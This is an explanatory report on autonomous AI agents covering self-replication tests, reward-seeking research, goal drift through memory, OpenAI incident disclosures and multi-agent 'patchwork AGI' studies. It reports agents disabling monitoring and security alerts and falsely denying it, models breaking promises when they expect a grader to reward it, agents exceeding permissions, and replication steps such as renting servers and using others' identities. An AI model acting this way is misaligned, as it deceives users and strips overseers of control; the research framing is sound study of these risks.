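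An agent can be cheap to run. One that wakes every 15 minutes and uses two cents' worth of model calls each time costs about $58 a month. To support itself, it would have to earn more than that and have an account that could receive the money. The model provider could still cancel its API key at any time. An owner who runs an open model at home doesn't need a provider or pay its fees, but still supplies the computer and electricity.

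Evaluators have separately tested the skills an agent would need to replicate itself, by asking agents to rent servers, obtain money, copy a model's parameters and set up a copy that keeps running. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, leading models could rent servers and copy parameters past weak security, but they had more trouble passing identity checks and building copies that would run reliably for long. Those models had time horizons of about an hour, so the results are a poor guide to the technical skill of agents in late 2026. Identity checks are a different obstacle because programming skill does not provide a passport or bank account, so an agent would have to use a person's identity, with or without permission.

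It could also use resources that someone else pays for, as computer worms do. *ASTELD* cites scans that found more than 15,000 OpenClaw installations that an attacker could take over by known methods. Such an installation typically holds a key for buying model calls and the logins to its owner's accounts, so whoever takes it over can buy model calls at the owner's expense and use those accounts.

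## Whether a system can come to pursue goals nobody gave it

An agent that runs continuously may pursue a goal for months, so it matters where the goal came from. In the email example, it came from the user, who typed "keep the inbox clear". Agents can also come to pursue goals that no user or developer chose.

### Four kinds of goal

- *A delegated goal* comes from a person. "Keep the inbox clear" is one, even though the program works out for itself which messages to answer.
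- *An instrumental subgoal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. In one of the scaffold comparisons, GPT-6 Astra installed speech-recognition software to get past a CAPTCHA. The user hadn't asked for the software, which was only a means of finishing the task.
- *A mislearned goal* comes from training that rewarded the right behaviour without fixing the reason for it. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end.
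- *A drifted goal* appears during deployment, when something the agent has stored changes what it works toward. Suppose the email program asks about three newsletters, gets an irritated reply and saves the note "user does not want questions". Months later it is declining invitations without asking, which the user never wanted.

These goals differ most in what it takes to remove them. An instrumental subgoal loses its purpose when the user cancels the task, though the agent may leave the software installed. Deleting the note reverses the drift, but someone has to find it first. A mislearned goal is part of the model's parameters, so every copy has it in every task, and removing it usually takes more training.

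Some subgoals help with almost any task. An agent that loses its password can't clear an inbox, book a flight or fix a bug, so agents with unrelated tasks may all have a reason to protect their access. They can have this reason without any desire to survive, if their tasks last long enough for losing access to matter.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning scores a model's actions but doesn't directly score its reasons for them. In every training level of the coin game, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same moves and score, so the scores could not favour the goal the researchers intended.

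*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generalises this point. Training makes a pattern of thought more common to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected. The result also depends on which patterns the model was likely to have in the first place. A "motivation" in this sense can be as small as a tendency to close every open bracket in code.

Language models can also learn to aim for a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates their attempts, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A game-playing boat that went round in circles was hacking its reward, but it couldn't seek reward because it had no concept of it. Conversely, a model might refrain from cheating on a programming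 test only because it expects a grader to notice. It would then be seeking reward without hacking it, and its behaviour would look correct.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when the habit of reasoning about the grader would spread. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an AI does this in 1% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the odds that an attempt includes grader reasoning rise by a fifth every round. About half of all attempts include it after 25 rounds, and 99% after 50.

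The advantage may not last that long, because the model is also getting better at doing the tasks in the ordinary way. Grader reasoning stops spreading at about 6% of attempts if ordinary attempts catch up after ten rounds, but reaches 94% if they take 40.

The variety of training tasks affects how long this takes. Tricks for winning one game are little help with a tax form, but working out what the grader rewards may help with both. If a developer spreads the same amount of training over more kinds of task, the model gets less practice at each but can practise reasoning about graders in all of them. In the toy model, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reasoning about the grader helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

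*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It similarly predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

This may not happen in every large training run. *Physics of RL* assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does not help attempts that include reasoning about the grader, and it acknowledges that this assumption is probably unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that such reasoning also uses resources. If it works only in combination with ordinary skill, improving the skill directly might be more efficient.

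Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several related motivations that training could favour about equally, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. One possible countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. A model that then exploits the grader is following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to defy them.

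### Testing whether models side with the grader

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its user do the same things whenever the grader rewards being helpful. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about each party:

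1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on about 9,000 invented documents, such as memos and blog posts, from which it would learn that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. For example, the grader might like double quotation marks and users single ones.
3. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared their code.

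If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would produce a gap in the other direction. The documents described what each party liked but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Putting the two parties in conflict proved essential. When Højmark and colleagues taught models about only one party's preference in early trials, the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

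To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

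They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training for OpenAI's o3 model. On average across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

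In a further test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
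|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading documents about a grader that rewards completion as it had before reading any documents. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise almost every time. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. Honest behaviour that depends this much on what the grader rewards could disappear when the model believes nobody is grading it.

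The results apply to unreleased checkpoints without safety training, and mostly to programming. The trend was strong in two of the four main programming tests and mixed in the others. The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its parameters. It doesn't show that the model has a goal that outlasts a task, since a model could aim for a high score in every session and do nothing in between.

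It is also unclear how common the effect is. On one feature of style, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests raised its average gap in favour of the grader from 33 points to 86, but the same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, showed a rise from only 2 to 15. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning to develop the habit, or it may be worse at working out that a grader exists, but one failed replication can't show which explanation is right.

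If a system does learn to seek reward, more varied training, the usual remedy for a mislearned goal, may not work. The designers of the coin game could have put the coin in different places, so that an agent that always ran right would lose points. But a competent reward-seeker works out what each new grader rewards and scores well on the new tasks too, so extra variety may not penalise reward-seeking and could even encourage it.

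### Goals that shift through memory

A model that finishes training with the goals its developers intended can still change its behaviour later if it learns during deployment. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that this is likely. Companies have a strong commercial reason to give agents memory, and a fact is worth remembering mainly because it changes what the agent does. Most remembered facts, such as which folder reports belong in, only help the agent with its existing goals, but some change what those goals mean in practice.

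A child who learns that meat comes from animals may become a vegetarian without adopting any new principle about cruelty. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and honest toward people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, and save that conclusion to its memory. Its stated values would stay the same, but it would apply them very differently. It might also learn, as some children do, that hiding information helps it achieve its goals.

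According to the essay, developers probably won't find it easy to block such lessons while keeping the useful ones. The essay also suggests that an agent might reflect on its values until they settle into a consistent set, which could be better or worse than the original.

Even rare changes could add up. Suppose an agent saves ten notes a day, and each note has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing how the agent understands its goal. If nobody reviews the notes, the chance of at least one such change within a hundred days is 63%. Nobody has measured the real chance, and many changes would be harmless.

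The evidence in the essay is anecdotal. Some users reported that chatbots came to say they were conscious and wanted to survive, possibly helped by a memory feature. Groups of models left to talk to each other at length have reportedly produced radical statements. The essay did not verify these reports, and a chatbot can produce such statements without acting on them. When the essay was published, its author knew of no agents that directed their own long-term memory. Agents that save notes and install skills are now common, so the question has become more practical.

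Experiments on drift within a single session are further along. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their standing instructions, then exposed them to competing goals. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the session history got longer. The models are old by late-2026 standards, and the experiment did not test notes that carry over between sessions.

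Forgetting a goal is a different problem from acquiring a new one. Akinrele and colleagues list goal drift and degrading memory among the recurring limitations of current agents. If repeated summarising erases a user's rule about a database, as in Du's example, the agent becomes less reliable without acquiring a goal of breaking the rule. To detect a new goal, an experimenter would have to show that the agent now works steadily toward something else, including in situations its notes don't mention.

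The essay suggests that researchers could cheaply test whether a system can come to pursue goals nobody gave it by using text-based virtual worlds. One way would be to give many copies of an agent the same assignment but different experiences, then present them all with the same new choice. Erasing the notes of half the copies before that choice would show how much of any difference in what they chose came from memory.

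### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that systems able to complete long tasks will also tend to "want" things. In his behavioural sense of the word, a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not the system has feelings.

Suppose an agent has to organise a conference for 300 people. The venue cancels, a speaker falls ill and the sponsor cuts the budget. Nobody could have written a rule for every such problem in advance, so an agent that succeeds must keep noticing what has gone wrong and finding another way. Such an agent wants the conference to happen, in Soares's sense of the word. On this view, a system that was good at long tasks but had none of this persistence would be very surprising.

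Put this way, the claim is close to true by definition, and it concerns only the assigned outcome. An agent that is good at getting around obstacles would be dangerous if it treated a person trying to stop it as another obstacle, or if training had made it just as persistent in pursuing a mislearned goal. Neither follows from the ability to finish a long task, because an agent could be equally persistent about a goal that includes stopping when the user says so.

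One critic of Soares expects most agency in practice to come from the scaffold, which prompts the model in a loop to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and review the result. Another compares the model to a calculator, which remains a tool even inside a larger machine whose goal is to maximise something. If this is right, people can remove the agency by switching off the loop.

The CAPTCHA case partly supports this reply. GPT-6 Astra solved the CAPTCHA only in the scaffold that automatically prompted it to continue, so part of the persistence came from ordinary code. But the model came up with the idea of using speech recognition itself. A model trained on long tasks may also need fewer reminders to keep going, just as models no longer need a prompt to reason step by step.

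The reply also depends on people keeping control of the scaffold. An agent that can edit the program around it, as OpenClaw can, might restore a timer its owner removed. Withdrawing the agency is much easier if the timer, the permissions and the stop command are kept where the agent can't change them.

The dispute has been hard to settle by prediction. The critic who attributed most of the agency to scaffolds gave a 70% chance that, by December 2025, AI would write novels that readers liked at least as much as a typical bookstore novel. The critic was 85% confident that, if this happened, a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like".

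Since then, the longest tasks that models can complete have grown to about a working week, yet most coding agents still do nothing after they finish. This is weak evidence that their goals end with the task, because the scaffold stops calling the model at that point, so any goal it still had could not affect anything. A more informative test would cancel a long task halfway through and leave the agent running with all its tools. If the agent kept working on the cancelled task, that would show that its persistence no longer depended on the user's request.

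### What OpenAI's incident reports show

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two October cases from real work, which OpenAI disclosed in 2026. One agent, while making a repair, turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's chat history as a reason to do this. Another agent, which was migrating a program, disconnected it from a monitoring system so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

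According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), both cases arose in internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe. In each, the agent considered whether to preserve the safeguard and interpreted a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agent pushed too hard on an assigned task, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet.

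Over-persistence fits the removal of the monitor quite well. The agent had been given the goal of matching the reference version, and the monitor was a difference to eliminate, so the removal can be explained without a separate wish to escape oversight. The false denial is harder to explain this way because it did nothing for the migration. The agent may have been trying to make its work look acceptable, as a reward-seeker would, or it may have lost track of what it had changed. The public account is too brief to show which.

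An agent with a benign motive can still cause harm. If it turns off a company's security alerts, the company is equally exposed whether the agent wanted to avoid detection or misunderstood an instruction. The remedy, however, depends on the motive. Clearer instructions and locked settings should help with an agent that is too persistent, but one that wanted to evade monitoring would look for a way around them.

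To show that agents have a lasting goal of evading oversight, researchers would need to find them weakening monitors across unrelated tasks, including tasks where doing so brings no benefit or makes the work harder. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The disclosed cases alone can't establish such a tendency, and neither can an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called that attack self-directed, but models can choose an attack nobody ordered as a way to reach a goal they were given.

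The disclosures also can't show how often agents misbehave. Estimating that would require knowing how many comparable tasks went without incident and how many incidents the company had missed or kept private. In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged a previously undisclosed episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, and promised a framework for future disclosures.

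Wider collections have the same limitation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. The catalogue includes only cases of this kind, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents deceive people in ordinary use. The cases do show that agents sometimes go beyond their instructions and conceal it, which is enough reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it has done.

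## Whether a network of limited programs can act as one general agent

The nine parts that a program needs to pursue a goal unsupervised could be split among several programs. One agent could watch for events, another could plan, and a third could hold the permission to act. General intelligence might be spread out the same way. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They argue that it may first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which is general alone, and call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. The idea resembles Drexler's services model, but they stress that such a network could form without anyone planning it, and that developers who test one system at a time might not notice.

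### From separate skills to a financial report

Their example is a financial report that may be beyond any one agent:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D runs code that finds trends in those figures.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

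To act as one general agent, a network of limited programs needs decomposition, which splits a job into pieces, and routing, which sends each piece to the agent best equipped for it. Suppose a report needs a search, an extraction and a calculation. Each of three agents succeeds 90% of the time at its own speciality and 30% of the time at each of the other two pieces. Any one agent working alone would complete the report in 8% of attempts (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3). With perfect routing, the three together would complete it in 73% (0.9³).

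Agents differ partly because developers give them different tools and scaffolds, and a scaffold that helps with tax returns may hinder other tasks. Cost is another reason. Tomašev and colleagues argue that most jobs don't justify the price of the best general model, so companies will keep buying cheaper, specialised ones.

Agents can use each other's skills only if they can connect, and two open standards make this easier. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), from 2024, gives agents a common way to reach tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents advertise their skills and pass tasks to one another. Connecting 20 agents to 50 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but only 70 adapters with one, because each agent and each tool needs a single adapter.

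Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. If agents remain hard to connect, the network will stay sparse, but if connecting them becomes nearly effortless, it could grow faster than people build safeguards for it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers it plausible that agents will come to interact with each other more than people interact with agents or with one another.

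### Joint abilities and group goals

The reporting network can do something that none of its members can, but that doesn't mean it has goals of its own. The user supplied the goal, and all four agents stop when the report is finished. Similarly, prices in a financial market combine what thousands of traders know, which gives the market an ability that no trader has, but the market isn't trying to achieve anything.

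The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) Tomašev and colleagues cite, set a higher standard. A group is an agent in their sense if it represents the world in some way, has motivations, and acts on both. They use a puzzle about majority voting to show how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three agents should approve a loan only if the borrower earns enough and the documents are genuine:

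| | Earns enough? | Documents genuine? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the agents vote directly on the loan, they reject it, which contradicts the majority's answers to the two questions. If they vote on the questions and draw the conclusion from the results, they approve a loan that two of the three would have rejected. A group that wants to be consistent may therefore have to hold some views that most of its members don't share.

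Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, observed something comparable in simulated consulting firms. When some agents refused to work on an ethically doubtful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the firm was less likely to refuse than a single agent using the same model. The firm's goal still came from the client, however.

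A network would have a goal of its own only if it kept steering toward an outcome as members came and went, much as a company can keep seeking profit after its whole staff has changed. A shared file of instructions that every new agent reads might be enough. If a person wrote the file, the goal is delegated. If the agents can edit it, their changes could add up to a goal that nobody chose, just as notes can shift a single agent's goal.

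Connected agents can also lack a common goal. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions for the same software project, without telling them about each other. The agents mistook each other's interference for deliberate obstruction and escalated, for example by disabling each other's accounts.

### Why the change could be slow or sudden

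A network could become general slowly, as companies connect more agents and its skills accumulate. Tomašev and colleagues think it could also happen suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator. In the example with three specialists, a network whose orchestrator assigned pieces at random would succeed on an average of 50% of the pieces and complete 12.5% of the reports. An orchestrator that always picked the right specialist would raise the completion rate to 73%, although none of the three agents had improved and their scores on their developers' own tests would stay the same. The network might not need an orchestrator if agents could find each other in directories or buy each other's services.

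The network could also hire people for physical work and other tasks that software can't do. Tomašev and colleagues would still call this patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the software alone set the objectives and coordinated the work.

They propose watching for several signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general.
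- New combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability at a growing rate.
- Lasting clusters of agents form that exchange large amounts of information, which they call "intelligence cores".

They accept that there may be no clear moment of arrival, in which case observers would have to follow trends rather than wait for a threshold.

The first sign is the most informative, but it requires a fair comparison. An evaluator must give the best single member the same tools, permissions and compute as the network, because an agent without a code tool will fail at calculations that its model could easily manage with one. Clusters are weaker evidence, since the agents of a busy shop and its delivery company would also form a cluster. The records needed to find clusters are also likely to belong to many companies.

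None of these signs would reveal a group goal. An experimenter could look for one by canceling a task midway, as in the test suggested for single agents, and by replacing the network's members one at a time.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 by showing that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up". This took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

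One agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to produce that much text, so only a group could have written it within a week. But the agents all ran on one advanced model, which makes this a poor example of limited specialists making up for each other's limitations. The figures also don't show how much the messages helped, which would require a comparison with agents that used as many tokens without communicating.

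Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons with smaller teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on six kinds of task, running each model as a single agent and in four types of team. The single agent was given the same total number of steps as the team.

| Task | One agent | Worst type of team | Best type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
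| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 35% |

Financial analysis, the task Tomašev and colleagues chose as their example, benefited most from dividing the work among agents. One agent could study regulation and news while a second read filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three actions in a fixed order, so the work could not be divided. The team of agents wasted effort by assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that they could all see.

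The gain in finance came from dividing the work among agents that had the same model and tools, and the single agent already succeeded a third of the time. The gain is therefore better evidence for decomposition than for complementary skills. Averaged over all tasks and team types, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the best type of team helped slightly with office tasks, where one agent already scored 63%.

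Comparing systems by the number of steps can still favour teams, which used more tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and a whole team the same limit on reasoning tokens for questions that required combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best type of team 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, they were almost level, at 42.6% and 42.3%.

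Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. A message that an agent writes from its context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. In principle, then, a single agent that sees the whole context and uses it well can't do worse than a team of agents. But the team did better when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, probably because working in steps helped it separate the useful text from the noise.

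Another fair comparison for a team is one model that answers the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies and found 123 cases in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with repeated answers. Teams did no better in 74% of all comparisons with repeated answers or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often teams help in general.

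Some results favour teams of agents. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate between agents gained 1.3 points over repeated answers at comparable compute, and a method that combines answers in layers gained 2.7 points. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a team of agents split the writing of verified programs into subgoals. Giving one team more compute was better than starting a second team until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For agents working in sequence, the threshold was about 22 calls.

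Most of these tests gave every agent the same information, while the patchwork hypothesis assumes that agents have different things to contribute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this case with five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. All five saw evidence that favoured a wrong answer, and each also held part of the evidence for the right one. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time, but the five debating agents were right only 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases. A stronger model might share much more, but the result shows that a network can fail to combine the evidence its agents already hold.

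### When nobody checks the whole

A team can also fail to do something that each of its members would have done alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

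No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the builders would give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of about $1,445 per patient.

The teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one team task appear to be a poor predictor of its behavior on another.

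Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one module, and the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. The average gap across models shrank from 24 points to four in a regression that accounted for those three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less on the news task, so diffusion of responsibility is unlikely to be the only cause.

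Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. The experiment used only Claude models, but the remedy makes sense for other models too, because it gives one agent in the network the overall view that an agent working alone has by default.

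### Agents that serve different people

Those programmers at least had a common assignment. A network that formed spontaneously would probably contain agents working for different people, the situation that Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied in 77 scenarios. They compared a coordinator, meaning one agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents shared a limited resource in each of four settings:

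| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team that could communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for research | share of best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | share of best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

These figures are for Claude Opus 5. In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

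The reasons differed between settings. In the budget scenarios, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Among the personal assistants, someone had nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the episodes the message had not reached that agent's context when it ordered. A protocol such as A2A can't ensure that an agent reads a delivered message before acting.

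Paliskara and colleagues found remedies for each setting. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 46% for trying again. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the team's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84% across all the scenarios. A team leader who ranked jobs by value also let teams of four and eight beat the coordinator on the computing budget. Separate agents can therefore work well together, but in these cases someone designed the remedies, and a network that grows by itself may have no one to do that.

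### Shared gaps, growing costs and better single models

Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies also share gaps in knowledge, which adding more copies doesn't fill.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) provides a way to calculate how much shared errors hurt performance. It compares giving a fixed compute budget to one strong agent with splitting it among many weaker ones that vote. In its model, an agent with compute x leans toward the right answer by an amount proportional to x^β. Splitting the budget equally among m agents divides each one's lean by m^β, while pooling m independent votes improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √m. The net effect is a factor of m^(1/2 − β), so many agents beat one only if β is below one-half.

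With β = 0.3, a hundred independent agents do 2.5 times as well as one strong agent on this measure. If the agents share a model and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their hundred votes are equivalent to only about five independent ones. The factor then drops to 0.55, so the single strong agent does better.

Discussion between agents can make shared errors more common. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests on exam questions, five agents were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five answers produced independently.

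Copies can also interfere with each other by making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests over two services. The groups left less capacity unused when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one.

The number of tokens needed for coordination can grow much faster than the number of agents. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest replies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that this uses as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r separate answers, where r is the fraction of an answer's tokens that the model writes instead of reading. With three rounds and r = 0.5, five agents use as many tokens as 35 answers, and fifty agents use as many as 2,600.

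A central orchestrator avoids this because the number of messages then grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But if 10,000 agents each sent it a 1,000-token report, it would receive ten million tokens, about 20 times what K2-Horizon can take in at once. A network of that size would need layers of managers or a way to ignore most of the reports, and either could lose information.

The rapid improvement of single models is probably the most serious problem for the hypothesis. When Tomašev and colleagues described the skills of AI agents as patchy, they noted that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. A year later, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. One such model, with a search tool and a command line, could fill all four roles in the financial report. Teams may still help with harder tasks, where a single agent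 often fails, but the first AGI is now less likely to consist entirely of narrow agents.

But better models do not remove differences in access. If a hospital, an insurer and a bank each keep their own records, no agent belonging to just one of them can settle a claim involving all three, however capable it is. Their agents would have to cooperate while serving different owners, as in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues.
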